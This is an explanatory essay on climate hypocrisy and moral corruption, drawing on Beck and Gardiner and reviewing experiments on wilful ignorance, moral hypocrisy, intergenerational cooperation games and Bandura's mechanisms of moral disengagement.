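In everyday speech, a hypocrite is someone who professes a standard, or claims credit for it, without living by it. The philosopher Valentin Beck thinks this is too loose. In *Climate hypocrisy and environmental integrity* (2023), he defines hypocrisy as a false show of virtue. On his account, hypocrites must intend to present themselves as meeting the standard, but they need not know that they fall short of it, because they may have deceived themselves about their conduct. Companies and governments can be hypocrites too.

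Suppose an environment minister says that people should fly less:

- **Failing her own standard.** She flies every week and openly admits that she should stop. Beck compares her position to that of a doctor who advises patients to give up smoking but admits that he can't do so himself.
- **Pretending to meet it.** She boards a train in front of photographers and flies home in secret.
- **Blaming others by it.** She scolds a family for its yearly flight to Spain and keeps quiet about her own flights, as if the rule did not apply to her.

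On Beck's account, the minister who admits her failure still ought to fly less, but she is not a hypocrite, because she deceives nobody about herself. A campaigner with a large carbon footprint is also not a hypocrite merely because she criticises an oil company for funding climate denial. She isn't accusing the company of flying too much, and governments and large companies have responsibilities that she doesn't share. She would become a hypocrite if she implied that she lived frugally.

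**Why hypocrisy doesn't refute the standard.** Smoking is just as dangerous if the doctor who warns against it smokes. His patients can learn something from his habit about his willpower, and perhaps his honesty, but not about the effects of smoking. Similarly, a minister's secret flights don't change how aviation affects the climate.

A person's conduct can matter more when others have only that person's word to rely on. If an engineer warned that a sea wall was about to fail and then bought a house behind it, the residents could reasonably wonder whether she believed her own warning. They should then ask another engineer to inspect the wall. Thousands of scientists have independently studied climate change, so any one campaigner's private life has almost no bearing on whether climate change is dangerous.

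People can use accusations of hypocrisy to excuse inaction. Beck traces the charge of "lifestyle hypocrisy" to at least 1993, when the radio host Rush Limbaugh accused Vice President Al Gore of it. Photographers later followed the climate activist Bill McKibben and published pictures of him carrying plastic shopping bags. As far as Beck knows, McKibben had never promised to give up plastic bags, so carrying them wasn't hypocritical.

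Even when accurate, such accusations shift attention from what governments should do to how their critics live. They can also comfort the audience. Someone who concludes that all environmentalists are frauds may feel free to ignore them, and may decide that the danger can't be serious if even they don't change their lives.

An accuser's motives don't settle whether an accusation is true. Beck accepts that someone can fairly expose a hypocrite without sharing the hypocrite's professed standard, just as a supporter of abortion rights can point out that an anti-abortion campaigner has had an abortion. He criticises fossil fuel lobbyists for exaggerating trivial faults, treating them as equal to serious ones, and showing no concern for honesty in their own conduct. He also cites a study which found that Chevron, ExxonMobil, BP and Shell had all increased their green rhetoric, but none was on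 course for a transition to clean energy.

Critics of inaction accuse others of hypocrisy too. McKibben has accused the Canadian and Australian prime ministers of talking about climate action while they promoted fossil fuel exports. Beck thinks this kind of criticism is constructive, because the critics are demanding that leaders do what they promised. A lobbyist who makes the same charge may only want to show that the promise was foolish.

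A hypocrite can stop being one by behaving better, openly admitting the failure, or abandoning the standard. Suppose two governments each start with emissions of 100 units. One promises to cut them to 50 and reaches only 80, but boasts that it is keeping its word. The other promises nothing and stays at 100. The first government is a hypocrite, even though it does less damage than the second. If voters punish hypocrisy and ignore emissions, the first government may find it easier to withdraw its promise than to keep it or admit failure.

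Beck therefore argues that the seriousness of hypocrisy depends on how much it hinders real improvement. A government that slightly exaggerates its progress while closing coal plants is less to blame than one that uses green language for years to hide its inaction. Beck draws on Kant's suggestion that people who act out a virtue sometimes grow into it. This may be too hopeful about governments, but critics can hold a government to the figure in even an insincere pledge, as Austen's readers can hold John Dashwood to his £3,000. By leaving the Paris Agreement, the United States removed the conflict between its policies and its pledge without having to cut its emissions.

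## What do experiments show about how people excuse themselves?

Rationalising is easier to detect in an experiment than in a government or an oil company, whose motives critics have to infer from documents and speeches. Experimenters can offer people a small temptation and an excuse for giving in, then take the excuse away and see how many still give in.

### Choosing not to know

*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Participants chose between two ways of paying themselves and an anonymous stranger. Option A paid the chooser $6 and the stranger $1, while option B paid each $5. Of the 19 choosers who saw all the amounts, 74 per cent took B, giving up a dollar so that the stranger would get four more.

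For another 32 choosers, the researchers hid the stranger's payments. A coin toss had decided whether to swap those payments between A and B, so A was as likely to pay the stranger $5 as $1. Choosers could click a button to see the payments for free, but 44 per cent of them didn't. When the payments had not been swapped, only 37 per cent of choosers took B.

Someone who clicks and then always protects the stranger earns $5.50 on average and leaves the stranger with $5. Someone who takes A without clicking earns $6 and leaves the stranger with $3 on average. Staying ignorant therefore earns the chooser 50 cents more and costs the stranger $2, on average.

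In a comment on the original paper, Larson and Capra (2009) tested whether people had avoided the information simply to save themselves a click. They repeated the experiment on paper with 54 students, half of them choosers. Each chooser had to open one of two folders, so looking and not looking took equal effort. With full information, 78 per cent chose the generous option. When they could avoid the information, 53 per cent did so, and only 22 per cent chose the generous option in the games where it cost them something. Even the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what, so the students had little reason to protect their image in anyone's eyes but their own.

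These samples were tiny, but other researchers have since repeated the design many times. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. On average, 40 per cent avoided the information, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when experimenters told people the consequences. The effect is real, but less than half the size of the 37-point drop in the original experiment.

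Why people avoid the information is less certain. Vu and colleagues think many people want an excuse that lets them keep a good opinion of themselves. As part of their evidence, Medical Xpress (2023) reports that people who chose to learn the consequences were 7 points more likely to be generous than people who received the information automatically. If people skipped the information at random, the two groups should have been equally generous, so less generous people seem more likely to stay ignorant. Some of them may want an excuse, while others just don't care what the stranger gets.

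Some people may simply not be paying attention. Tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) point out in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* that a person who doesn't know the stranger's payment has no reason to turn down the extra dollar, so an inattentive person will look just as selfish as a calculating one. To separate the motives, they had people make three kinds of choice about money for charity, in an online study that began with more than a thousand participants.

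| Choice | Plausible reasons to stay ignorant | Stayed ignorant | Change in choices when ignorance was possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between oneself and a charity | Wanting an excuse, avoiding a hard choice, inattention | 22.5% | 12.1 points |
| Between two charities, with one option fairer and the other raising more in total | Avoiding a hard choice, inattention | 20.4% | 12.5 points |
| Between two charities, with one option plainly better | Inattention | 13.5% | 5.7 points |

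People avoided information almost as often when they had nothing to gain as when their own money was at stake. Of those who stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake, 41 per cent did so only in that case, and about half of this group had been generous when they could see the charity's payment. By this measure, only 21 per cent of the ignorance looked like excuse-seeking, while 33 per cent looked like inattention and 19 per cent like reluctance to face a hard choice.

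These percentages are rough, because the researchers inferred people's motives from one or two decisions of each kind, and less generous and less conscientious participants were more likely to drop out. The study also found that less generous people were more likely to skip the information even in the third kind of choice, where skipping it could not excuse anything. This weakens the 7-point difference as evidence of excuse-seeking.

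Wilful ignorance is most relevant to selective attention. The 2026 results suggest that fewer people deliberately avoid information than the early experiments implied, and that more just never get round to reading it. The councillor who avoids the sea-wall report because of what it might cost is an example of the first group, and her colleague who hasn't got round to it is an example of the second.

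Excuses also seem to matter only when people feel they need them. *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* found no such effect when participants could take bribes. This may be because the norm against taking bribes is less settled than the norm of sharing, so participants had less guilt to avoid. This explanation fits Gardiner's definition, in which moral corruption weakens a claim that people already feel.

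Linh Vu, who led the meta-analysis, suggests that moralistic language may make wilful ignorance worse by threatening people's self-image, though she says researchers still need to test this. She recommends making the ethical option the default instead. If she is right about the language, calling a debate morally corrupt could lead some participants to stop listening.

### Flipping a coin in private

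In the 1990s the psychologist C. Daniel Batson devised an experiment in which people could make a show of fairness and then cheat unobserved. Each participant assigned two tasks, one to themselves and one to a stranger. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull. *In a Very Different Voice* (1997), by Batson and colleagues, reports that when nobody mentioned morality, 16 of 20 people took the better task, though only one later called this moral.

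The experimenters then told another 20 people that they could flip a coin. Ten did so, and nine of them took the better task. A fair coin would favour at least nine people out of ten in only about one in 93 sets of ten flips. Those who ignored the result were hypocrites in the ordinary sense, since they chose a fair procedure and didn't follow it.

Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, considered two explanations for how participants still managed to feel moral. Participants might misperceive what they had done, or they might avoid comparing it with their standards. The evidence favoured avoidance. When participants sat facing a mirror, which tends to make people compare their behaviour with their standards, those who flipped the coin shared out the tasks fairly.

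Batson, Thompson and Chen (2002), in a follow-up also called *Moral hypocrisy*, tested some innocent explanations for the cheating. They found no evidence that people cheated because the standard of fairness wasn't prominent enough. People who took the better task after a coin flip also rated their conduct as more moral, and the ratings of people who had won the flip honestly did not explain this.

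Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange (2019), in *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, ran the experiment online with 1,151 participants, who divided a 5-minute and a 20-minute arithmetic task between themselves and a partner. In the two studies that used participants' own coins, 68 and 69 per cent of those who chose to flip reported winning the short task. The data can't identify individual liars, but a fair coin should have given the short task to only about half. This implies that between a third and two-fifths of those who lost the flip misreported the result, compared with about four-fifths in Batson's much smaller group.

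In the same two larger studies, 45 and 53 per cent openly took the short task without flipping a coin. Only about 8 per cent of all participants appear to have flipped one and lied about it. Most of those who acted selfishly were clearly not hypocrites, though online workers who will never meet their partner may feel little pressure to look fair.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion*, told Chinese students that a computer would draw tasks at random, but programmed it to give everyone maths problems instead of a picture game. They could therefore identify each student who cheated by claiming the game. Among students in a neutral mood, those who had to keep a complicated string of letters and numbers in mind were less likely to cheat than those with an easy string. This suggests that justifying oneself takes some mental effort.

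However, the evidence for that is mixed. Tiring students out with a different task seemed to increase cheating slightly, and neither manipulation made a difference after the students looked at upsetting pictures of war. The researchers did not measure justifications directly.

Other work on hypocrisy has held up less well than Batson's. In 2007 Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno reported that people forgive a transgression more readily when a member of their own group commits it. Robertson and colleagues repeated the study with 610 Americans in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"* (2024), which FORRT's online atlas of replications lists as a failed replication in its entry *Moral Hypocrisy*. Evidence about private cheating by individuals is therefore a weak basis for claims about how parties or nations excuse their own members.

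### Passing costs to later groups

The experiments on money and coins involve one victim who is alive now. Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues (2013) added later generations in *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*. The idea came from a 1995 essay by the economist Thomas Schelling, according to the Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection*.

*Delayed gratification hurts climate change cooperation* (2013) reports an experiment in which each group had to pay enough of its own money into a common fund to avert a simulated climate disaster. Some groups would receive a cash reward the day after reaching the target, and others several weeks later. For a third set, the researchers would spend the reward on planting trees, whose benefits would arrive over decades and go mostly to other people. Delaying the cash reduced cooperation somewhat. When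 the reward was trees, every group missed the target, even though many members had invested at first.

This is good evidence of the temptation behind intergenerational buck-passing, but we can learn little from it about excuses, because nobody asked the players to justify themselves. The trees also differed from the cash in several ways. A player may have cared about later generations but doubted that a few trees would help them. In Edge's *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation*, Jacquet noted that the players were anonymous and could not reward or punish one another, so real groups might do better.

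### Why a binding vote worked

Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperating with the future*, found a rule that made groups do much better. They recruited Americans online into groups of five, and each group represented a generation. A generation started with a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, every later group got nothing. After each generation there was an 80 per cent chance of another.

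When members decided separately, 68 per cent took no more than their fair share of 10 units. Yet only 4 of the 18 pools that had a second generation survived the first, and none lasted to a fourth. In another 20 games, each member proposed an amount and everyone received the median, the middle of the five proposals. All 20 pools survived every generation.

Suppose three members want to take 10 units each and two want to take 20:

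| Rule | Total taken | Does the pool refill? |
|---|---|---|
| Each member decides alone | 70 | No |
| A vote binds all five | 50 | Yes |
| A vote binds the three moderate members only | 70 | No |

Hauser and colleagues found that groups did far worse when two of the five members could ignore the vote than when it bound everyone. When the researchers simulated longer games from their participants' choices, 84 per cent of pools survived 15 generations under a fully binding vote, compared with 1.5 per cent under a partially binding one. They compare the partially binding vote to the Kyoto Protocol.

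Voting may have made people feel more responsible, or it may only have given power to those who already did, a question raised in a commentary on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog. If 68 per cent of people are moderate and groups of five form at random, about 15 per cent of groups will have five moderate members, but 81 per cent will have at least three, a majority. Most of the improvement could therefore have occurred without anyone behaving differently.

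But the binding vote did change people's behaviour. The share who chose 10 units or fewer rose from 68 to 88 per cent, so that these moderates were the majority in 99 per cent of groups. Hauser and colleagues attribute the rise to people willing to hold back if others do too. A binding vote assures them that nobody in their own generation will take more.

Voting may also make generosity less of a sacrifice. A member who decides alone and takes 10 units gives up another 10 for certain. In a vote, if 88 per cent of the other members are moderate, one member's choice changes the majority only about 7 per cent of the time. Some people may have voted for restraint because it let them feel generous with little chance of losing units. Voting may still preserve the pool for later generations when voters' motives are mixed.

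A newer experiment suggests that people excuse themselves more easily when others are deciding alongside them. *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future* (Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar game played at a science festival in Montpellier. Each generation was either one person who made the whole decision or three people who chose separately. In both versions, a greedy player could earn up to €9 and a restrained one €4.50.

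Of the 137 people who decided alone, 97.8 per cent left enough for the next generation. Of the 123 who decided in groups of three, only 69.9 per cent kept to their fair share in the first generation. Gardiner's model predicts that every generation will take the benefit, but nearly all of those who decided alone gave it up for the sake of later people who could do nothing for them in return.

Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations for what went wrong in groups of three. Some players may have expected the others to be greedy and thought their own restraint would be wasted, which may have been an honest mistake. Some may instead have told themselves that the other players would save the pool anyway, which is a convenient excuse. The experimenters didn't ask players what they expected, so they can't tell which belief was more common. People who attend science festivals are also probably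 more concerned about the environment than most.

A binding vote works only if most voters already want to protect the future. It also worked less well when groups had to give up more. The chance that a pool survived fell by about 15 percentage points for every 10-unit cut in the amount a group could safely take. In a comparison of 128 countries, Hauser and colleagues report that more democratic countries have more sustainable energy policies, but such countries differ in many other ways that could explain this.

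The players also knew the exact limit, so none of them could claim that the science was unsettled or that 60 units might be safe. Real voters can make such claims more easily. *Expressive voting versus information avoidance* describes an experiment on climate mitigation in which participants could avoid learning what harm their choices did. They made fewer selfish choices when they could see the harm from the start, both when they chose alone and when they voted, although the difference varied with the voting rule. Voting can therefore restrain a selfish minority while still allowing the majority to avoid learning about the harm.

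Other remedies have had partial success. Lohse and Waichman (2020) let members of a generation punish one another, which helped somewhat (*The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*). Kamijo and colleagues found that groups of three left more for their successors when one member had the job of speaking for future people (*Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*).

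### From a dollar to a catastrophe

Hauser's participants could earn a bonus of at most a dollar, so it is hard to say how people would behave if the stakes were much larger. A company that stands to lose billions has a far stronger motive to ignore harm than someone who stands to lose 50 cents. But people may also take more care when lives depend on them, and a player who keeps a few dollars may reasonably think the choice too trivial to need much moral thought.

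The games are also simpler than any real catastrophe. Players know the rules, the harm follows with certainty, and they decide within minutes. People who deal with a long-term risk may spend decades arguing about how likely it is and who should act. Hardly any of these experiments let participants argue. Someone choosing alone at a computer has nobody to help them find excuses, as Fanny helped John Dashwood when she talked him out of giving his half-sisters £3,000.

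A company whose press office never sees its scientists' reports can behave like someone who refuses to click the button, even if nobody there is wilfully ignorant. The remedy would be to change who receives the reports. Experiments on individuals can show that a motive exists, but finding out whether it affected an institution's decision requires records from inside that institution.

### Does one worry drive out another?

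Many psychologists have suspected that people have a "finite pool of worry", so concern about one danger leaves less for others. The COVID-19 pandemic was an unplanned test of this idea.

Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020, soon after the first wave of COVID-19 infections. In a 2021 paper, they reported little sign that concern about climate change had fallen. Respondents rated climate change a bigger threat than COVID-19.

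Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh reached a different conclusion in 2022 after studying Twitter posts about climate change from 2019 to 2021. On days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths, people posted less about the climate, and their posts expressed less fear and anger. Smirnov and Hsieh took this as support for the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis.

The two results are compatible if the pandemic reduced attention to climate change more than worry about it. Matthew Sisco, Elke Weber and colleagues tested this using Twitter data and surveys from the United States, Italy and China. They found that attention to the pandemic displaced attention to climate change, but people who became more worried about COVID-19 tended to become more worried about the climate too.

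Distraction here means a loss of attention, and these findings support it. People can keep telling pollsters that climate change is a grave threat while hardly thinking about it from week to week, so a politician who cites steady public concern as proof that nobody has been distracted is using the wrong measure. But the surveys can't show whether anyone used the pandemic as an excuse, and people who tweet are an unrepresentative minority and may have kept reading about the climate without posting.

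### Bandura's eight mechanisms

The psychologist Albert Bandura developed a better-known list of the ways people excuse themselves. He argued that most people avoid wrongdoing partly because they expect to feel guilty about it, and he called the ways they switch off that guilt "moral disengagement". He described eight, which the table applies to a town council that has decided not to repair its sea wall.

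| Bandura's mechanism | What a councillor might say | Closest item in Gardiner's account |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | "The money will pay for a school." | Selective attention, if the school is a pretext |
| Euphemistic labelling | "We are taking a maintenance holiday." | False witness, if it misleads people |
| Advantageous comparison | "The next town spends even less." | Complacency |
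| Displacement of responsibility | "The ministry told us to save money." | Unwarranted deference, in part |
| Diffusion of responsibility | "We all voted for it, so don't blame me." | None |
| Disregarding or distorting consequences | "It won't flood." | Distraction, selective attention, unreasonable doubt, delusion |
| Dehumanisation | "Only squatters live down there." | None |
| Attribution of blame | "They chose to live by the sea." | None |

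Gardiner's and Bandura's lists overlap most on consequences, where Gardiner makes finer distinctions. Bandura has one mechanism for people who never look at the harm, people who dispute it and people who sincerely believe it won't happen, though correcting each group would take different evidence. Gardiner also includes pandering and hypocrisy, which depend on an audience, whereas Bandura was mainly interested in how people quiet their own consciences.

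Displacement of responsibility and unwarranted deference are easy to confuse. A councillor who says the ministry made him do it may still know that the wall is failing, whereas one who defers to the ministry's engineers lets them decide what he believes about the wall.

Diffusion of responsibility is the most important omission from Gardiner's list, because experiments support it directly. In 1975 Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson asked students to punish other people's mistakes with what the students thought were electric shocks. The students chose stronger shocks when they shared responsibility with others, and when they had overheard someone describe the victims in degrading terms. Similarly, Dana and colleagues found that more people chose selfishly in decisions about money when two people had to choose and either could ensure a fair result. Gardiner does discuss how climate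 change spreads responsibility across many countries and people, but he treats this as part of the problem's structure, not as an excuse people can use.

Dehumanisation and blame may matter less for long-term risks, since it is hard to despise people who don't exist yet or to accuse them of causing a flood. But people can discount future generations' needs in milder ways, such as by assuming that they will be rich enough to move. Fanny Dashwood makes a similar argument in *Sense and Sensibility* when she tells her husband John that his half-sisters won't need his money.

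## How can the mechanisms be told apart, from each other and from honest disagreement?

An official who puts off building a flood defence may be distracted, deluded or eager to please voters, or he may have a good reason to wait. His critics can't tell which from the delay alone. They need to know what each mechanism distorts and what evidence it would leave. The table compares the eight mechanisms on Gardiner's list and unwarranted deference. Gardiner does not make this comparison.

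| Mechanism | What it distorts | Whom it misleads | Must the agent know? | What evidence would show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Attention | The agent, the public or both | No | He moved time and money to another issue and never returned to the risk, even when the other issue eased |
| Complacency | Attention | The agent and those who rely on him | No | He stopped checking after a first visible effort |
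| Selective attention | Attention | The agent and his audience | No | He kept citing the reasons for delay and omitting the rest after others had pointed out the gap |
| Unreasonable doubt | Belief | The agent, or only his audience if he fakes the doubt | No | He demanded more proof than the decision needed, or went on doubting after he got the proof he had asked for |
| Unwarranted deference | Belief | The agent and those who rely on him | No | He followed an adviser without checking her competence or independence |
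| Delusion | Belief | The agent | No, he must sincerely believe | His private notes show that he knew the evidence and still believed the opposite |
| Pandering | Report or conduct | The people he wants to please | He must know what they want, but not that it is inadequate | He asked what would be popular and never asked what would work |
| False witness | Report | The people who rely on the report | He must know that it is false, or that he has not checked it | Records available to him contradict what he said |
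| Hypocrisy | Conduct, and how he presents it | The people who judge his character | He must mean to look as if he meets the standard, but may not know that he falls short | His conduct does not match the standard he claims to meet |

None of the nine mechanisms requires a deliberate lie, so showing that an official was sincere does little to clear him. The mechanisms also overlap. For example, a hypocrite who boasts about his record usually gives a false report of it too, and critics can apply both labels if they have evidence for both.

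### One delay, several causes

Suppose a county official called Harris has to decide whether to build a flood barrier. It would cost £60 million over the next five years, and most of the floods it would prevent would come after 2060. Harris retires in six years. He has put off the decision three times.

He may have spent the whole period dealing with a bus strike (distraction), or closed the file when he saw that the county had bought a new pump (complacency). He may know the exact price of the barrier but never have asked what a flood would cost (selective attention). Perhaps he has read everything but wants another thirty years of river records (unreasonable doubt). He may be relying on the company that owns the site and doesn't want to sell it (unwarranted deference), or he may feel sure, despite the measurements, that the river will not rise (delusion).

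He could also have pandered to voters by building a riverside park instead, guessing that they would prefer it. If he told the council that its engineers had advised waiting when they hadn't, he is a false witness. If he accepted an award for protecting future generations without acting on the plans, he is a hypocrite. The false report and the award may not have caused the delay, but they protect it from criticism.

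Harris may also have an honest reason to wait. The engineers may be about to test a design that costs half as much. Whatever the reason, the townspeople see only that there is no barrier.

These mechanisms can also lead to one another. In the first year Harris really is busy with the strike. In the second he asks the landowner for advice, because the landowner answers quickly, and learns that the flood forecasts are uncertain. He gives this uncertainty as a reason to demand more records. Residents complain, so he builds a park with a low wall along the river. His press office announces that the town is now safe, and after reading this in the newspaper several times he comes to believe it. When he retires, his successor sees the project recorded as finished and turns to other work.

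The successor is complacent, but she gains nothing from the delay and had no wish to excuse it. She has inherited a belief that spread because it suited Harris. Correcting one part of the reasoning may not end the delay. If another engineer shows that the landowner was wrong, Harris can still cite the park as a reason to wait.

### When is the charge justified?

On Gardiner's definition, moral corruption involves bending a moral claim to suit one's wishes, so identifying a mechanism is not enough to show it. A critic also needs evidence that Harris would have reasoned differently if the barrier had been convenient for him.

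One test is whether a decision-maker examines welcome and unwelcome arguments with equal care. They fail it if they send an engineers' report back three times for new calculations but accept a two-page memo favouring delay on the day it arrives.

But unequal scrutiny can be honest. In *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, Druckman and McGrath (2019) reviewed research on why Democrats and Republicans disagree about climate change. Many explain the disagreement by saying that people reject information that contradicts what they already believe. Druckman and McGrath argued that the evidence fits equally well with people trying to be accurate but differing about which sources are credible. If the county's engineers have been badly wrong about the river twice before, Harris has good reason to check their work more carefully than anyone else's.

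In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) found a way to separate the two explanations. Participants first estimated a quantity, giving a number they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. A source of unknown reliability then told them that the true answer was either higher or lower than their guess. Since they had considered both equally likely, neither message gave them any reason to trust the source more or less. Yet on climate change and six other topics, including crime and immigration, their trust depended on whether the message suited their politics.

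This is good evidence that people judge sources by whether they like the message. But the motive in Thaler's experiment was party loyalty, which is different from a wish to leave costs to later generations. It would also be hard to repeat the experiment on an official at work. A critic could ask Harris for his best guess at the cost of the barrier, then show him higher and lower estimates from consultants he had never heard of. If he trusted only the higher ones, the critic would have some reason for suspicion, but he might have other reasons to trust them.

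A second test is whether he can say in advance what would change his mind. Harris might say he will approve the barrier if the river passes a certain height twice in the next three winters. It must be possible to meet the condition before it is too late to build. Asking for thirty more years of records would not qualify if the engineers expect serious floods in twenty. He should also write the condition down, because it is easy to misremember having asked for more evidence.

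This test works for factual claims but much less well for moral ones. Someone who believes slavery is wrong doesn't have to name an observation that would change her mind. If Harris thinks the county should put its poorest living residents before people born after 2060, critics have to argue with him about ethics. They can still ask whether he applies the principle elsewhere, such as when the county spends money on a golf course.

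The third test compares what someone says in private with what he says in public. It is the best test for false witness, and it exposed the gap between ExxonMobil's scientists and its chief executives. But it misses people who have persuaded themselves. John Dashwood would pass, since he believes every excuse he gives for keeping his half-sisters' money. The test also catches some innocent people. A minister who argued against a cabinet decision in private may defend it in public because ministers are expected to support what the cabinet decides.

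### How much should each clue count?

Some behaviour looks suspicious but is nearly as common among honest people as among corrupt ones. Suppose a journalist knows of 100 officials in Harris's position and thinks 30 of them are corrupt. Before she learns anything about Harris himself, she puts the chance that he is corrupt at 30 per cent.

She then hears him call for more research. She expects 80 per cent of corrupt officials to do this, but also 60 per cent of honest ones, because more research is often useful. That makes 24 corrupt officials and 42 honest ones, so the chance that Harris is corrupt is 24 out of 66, or 36 per cent, only slightly higher than the 30 per cent she started with.

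Next, suppose she had asked him what evidence would change his mind. She expects 60 per cent of corrupt officials to refuse to name any, but only 10 per cent of honest ones. The table shows how each reply would change her starting figure of 30 per cent.

| What Harris does | Corrupt officials who would do it | Honest officials who would do it | Chance that Harris is corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for more research | 24 of 30 | 42 of 70 | 36% |
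| Refuses to name any evidence | 18 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 72% |
| Names some evidence | 12 of 30 | 63 of 70 | 16% |

Her question is a fair test because his answer could have counted in his favour. It would not have been a test if every possible answer had made her more suspicious.

Critics can go wrong by counting the same weak clue many times. If Harris calls for more research in ten speeches, and the journalist treats each speech as fresh evidence, she will end up 88 per cent sure that he is corrupt. But an honest official who thinks the river needs more study will also say so ten times, so the nine speeches after the first add almost no evidence.

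The result also depends on her starting estimate. If she had thought that only 10 of the 100 officials were corrupt, his refusal to name any evidence would have raised the chance that he was corrupt to 40 per cent, so he would still probably be honest. These percentages are invented, and a real critic would have to estimate them. Someone who already dislikes Harris will be tempted to set the starting estimate too high, which is a way of rationalising an accusation.

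### Bad motives and good arguments

Even if Harris is corrupt, the river may need more study, and supporters of the barrier still have to answer his argument. His motives matter more when residents have to take his word, for instance about a survey he won't publish. They also affect the remedy, because an honest doubter needs better evidence, while a corrupt one may need a deadline or a colleague who can overrule him.

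In his 2026 reply to critics, Gardiner extends the charge of moral corruption to several rival views. He says that forcing every problem into a familiar critique, such as that of capitalism, can be a form of corruption, and that vague talk of "self-interest" can, in extreme cases, become a means of it. In *We Never Had Paris*, he writes that defending weak agreements as the best available also risks corruption.

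He hedges these remarks and gives ordinary arguments alongside them. For example, he objects that people who appeal to self-interest switch between several meanings of the term, from a person's short-term income to the welfare of a nation over centuries. This objection is good whether or not anyone is corrupt, and the charge of corruption adds nothing to it. A critic who finds possible corruption in nearly every rival view also makes the accusation less informative, much as the journalist can learn little about Harris from calls for more research.

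### Could anything count against the theory?

Gardiner calls his account of the perfect moral storm a bold hypothesis that events could have falsified. Many people once resisted it or expressed confidence in the climate negotiations, and he counts the failures since then in its favour. This is a fair point against anyone who says the theory was always trivially true, because it would have been wrong if the rich countries had made deep and expensive emissions cuts in the 1990s, mainly for the sake of people not yet born.

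Gardiner's reply to UNEP made clear that modest progress would not refute the theory, but *We Never Had Paris* does state a condition for changing one's mind. Progress would have to be so substantial, and of the right kind, that it was no longer plausible to see the process as a shadow solution. Gardiner gives no figure or date, so defenders of the theory could keep finding that description plausible for a long time.

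A model from his 2011 book, which he quotes again in 2026 and calls very simplistic, is more precise. It leads him to expect:

- **1990 to 2009:** very weak action.
- **2010 to 2029:** better but still modest action, including some research on geoengineering.
- **2030 to 2049:** further improvement in cutting emissions, while the main effort goes into adaptation, military spending and geoengineering research.

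Events have roughly matched the first two predictions so far. But someone unfamiliar with the perfect moral storm might also have expected slow improvement, since clean energy was getting cheaper and the damage more visible, so the match does little to favour Gardiner's model. The third prediction is a better test, because the model would be hard to defend if governments after 2030 put most of their effort into cutting emissions instead of into sea walls and armies.

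Gardiner also claims both that people now in power will do too little for later generations and that they will distort their thinking and talk to hide this. These claims need separate evidence. Weak policies support the first, but do not on their own support the second. A government that said openly, "We could protect people in the 2100s, but we would rather spend the money on ourselves," would confirm the first claim and count against the second. Very few governments talk like this, which gives Gardiner some support. But politicians avoid blunt admissions on most subjects, so the lack of them here is fairly weak evidence.

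### Ordinary diplomacy

Schmidtz and Shahar, who think the climate talks failed for ordinary reasons, point out that one president wins applause for a promise and a later president inherits the duty to keep it. Negotiators also face pressure to tie climate policy to other causes, such as trade or reparations.

They place more hope in local action and new technology. They argue that extreme poverty fell from over 43 per cent of the world's population in 1972 to under 10 per cent mainly through trade, growth and medical advances that no global agreement had planned. Their example of successful diplomacy is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. American companies had resisted controls but changed their position as they developed substitutes and faced local regulation. The treaty worked partly because cooperation had already become cheaper.

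Gardiner replies that his theory leaves open whether diplomacy usually fails. He thinks the way countries negotiate today is more a symptom of the problem than its main cause. If the theory also explains failures on other subjects, he thinks that counts in its favour. He welcomes local action but points out that nobody leaves national defence to individuals and towns.

The two explanations partly overlap. A president who takes the praise and leaves the burden to a successor is also passing the buck, but over a few years rather than generations. The Montreal case also fits Gardiner's view quite well, because people alive at the time stood to gain from protecting the ozone layer.

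If moral corruption leads leaders to praise weak climate agreements to hide a wrong against later generations, they should exaggerate more about climate than about subjects where the costs fall on the living. Researchers could compare leaders' statements about weak climate agreements with their statements about weak trade agreements. If leaders exaggerated equally about both, it would look like ordinary political salesmanship. Gardiner leaves a wider comparison with other failures of diplomacy for another occasion, but without one his evidence cannot rule out this simpler explanation.

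He does quote Elisa Morgera, the UN special rapporteur on climate change, who suggests that the climate regime locked in an ineffective approach, "maybe unconsciously". She thinks a generation of lawyers and negotiators may have believed in good faith that small changes would be enough. She also called the UN climate secretariat's overly congratulatory account of its own work "extremely problematic". If she is right on both points, honest people built a weak system and its managers now oversell it, so critics would have to judge the two groups separately.

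### Capitalism

Fritsch (2026), in *Intergenerational Tyranny and Capitalist Markets*, accepts Gardiner's account but considers it incomplete. Governments depend on private companies for jobs, taxes and investment. A company that dislikes a climate law can fund the law's opponents or threaten to move abroad. Competition also forces most companies to think only a few years ahead. Fritsch calls the result "economic corruption". He thinks ending it is necessary but not sufficient for protecting the climate.

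Fritsch also answers the philosopher Darrel Moellendorf, who argued that cheap renewable energy has weakened Gardiner's case. On Moellendorf's view, if clean power costs less than coal, the present generation no longer has to sacrifice anything for later ones. Fritsch replies that investors care about profit, not price, and that fossil fuels often remain more profitable, partly because governments subsidise them. He notes that emissions and investment in new fossil fuel projects have both risen since the Paris Agreement.

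Gardiner considers his theory a necessary and central part of the explanation but grants that it is incomplete. He is willing to add economic corruption, provided the term covers more than capitalism, and would also accept cultural, racial and other kinds. These additions would make the theory more complete but also harder to test, since a failure that one kind of corruption did not explain could always be attributed to another.

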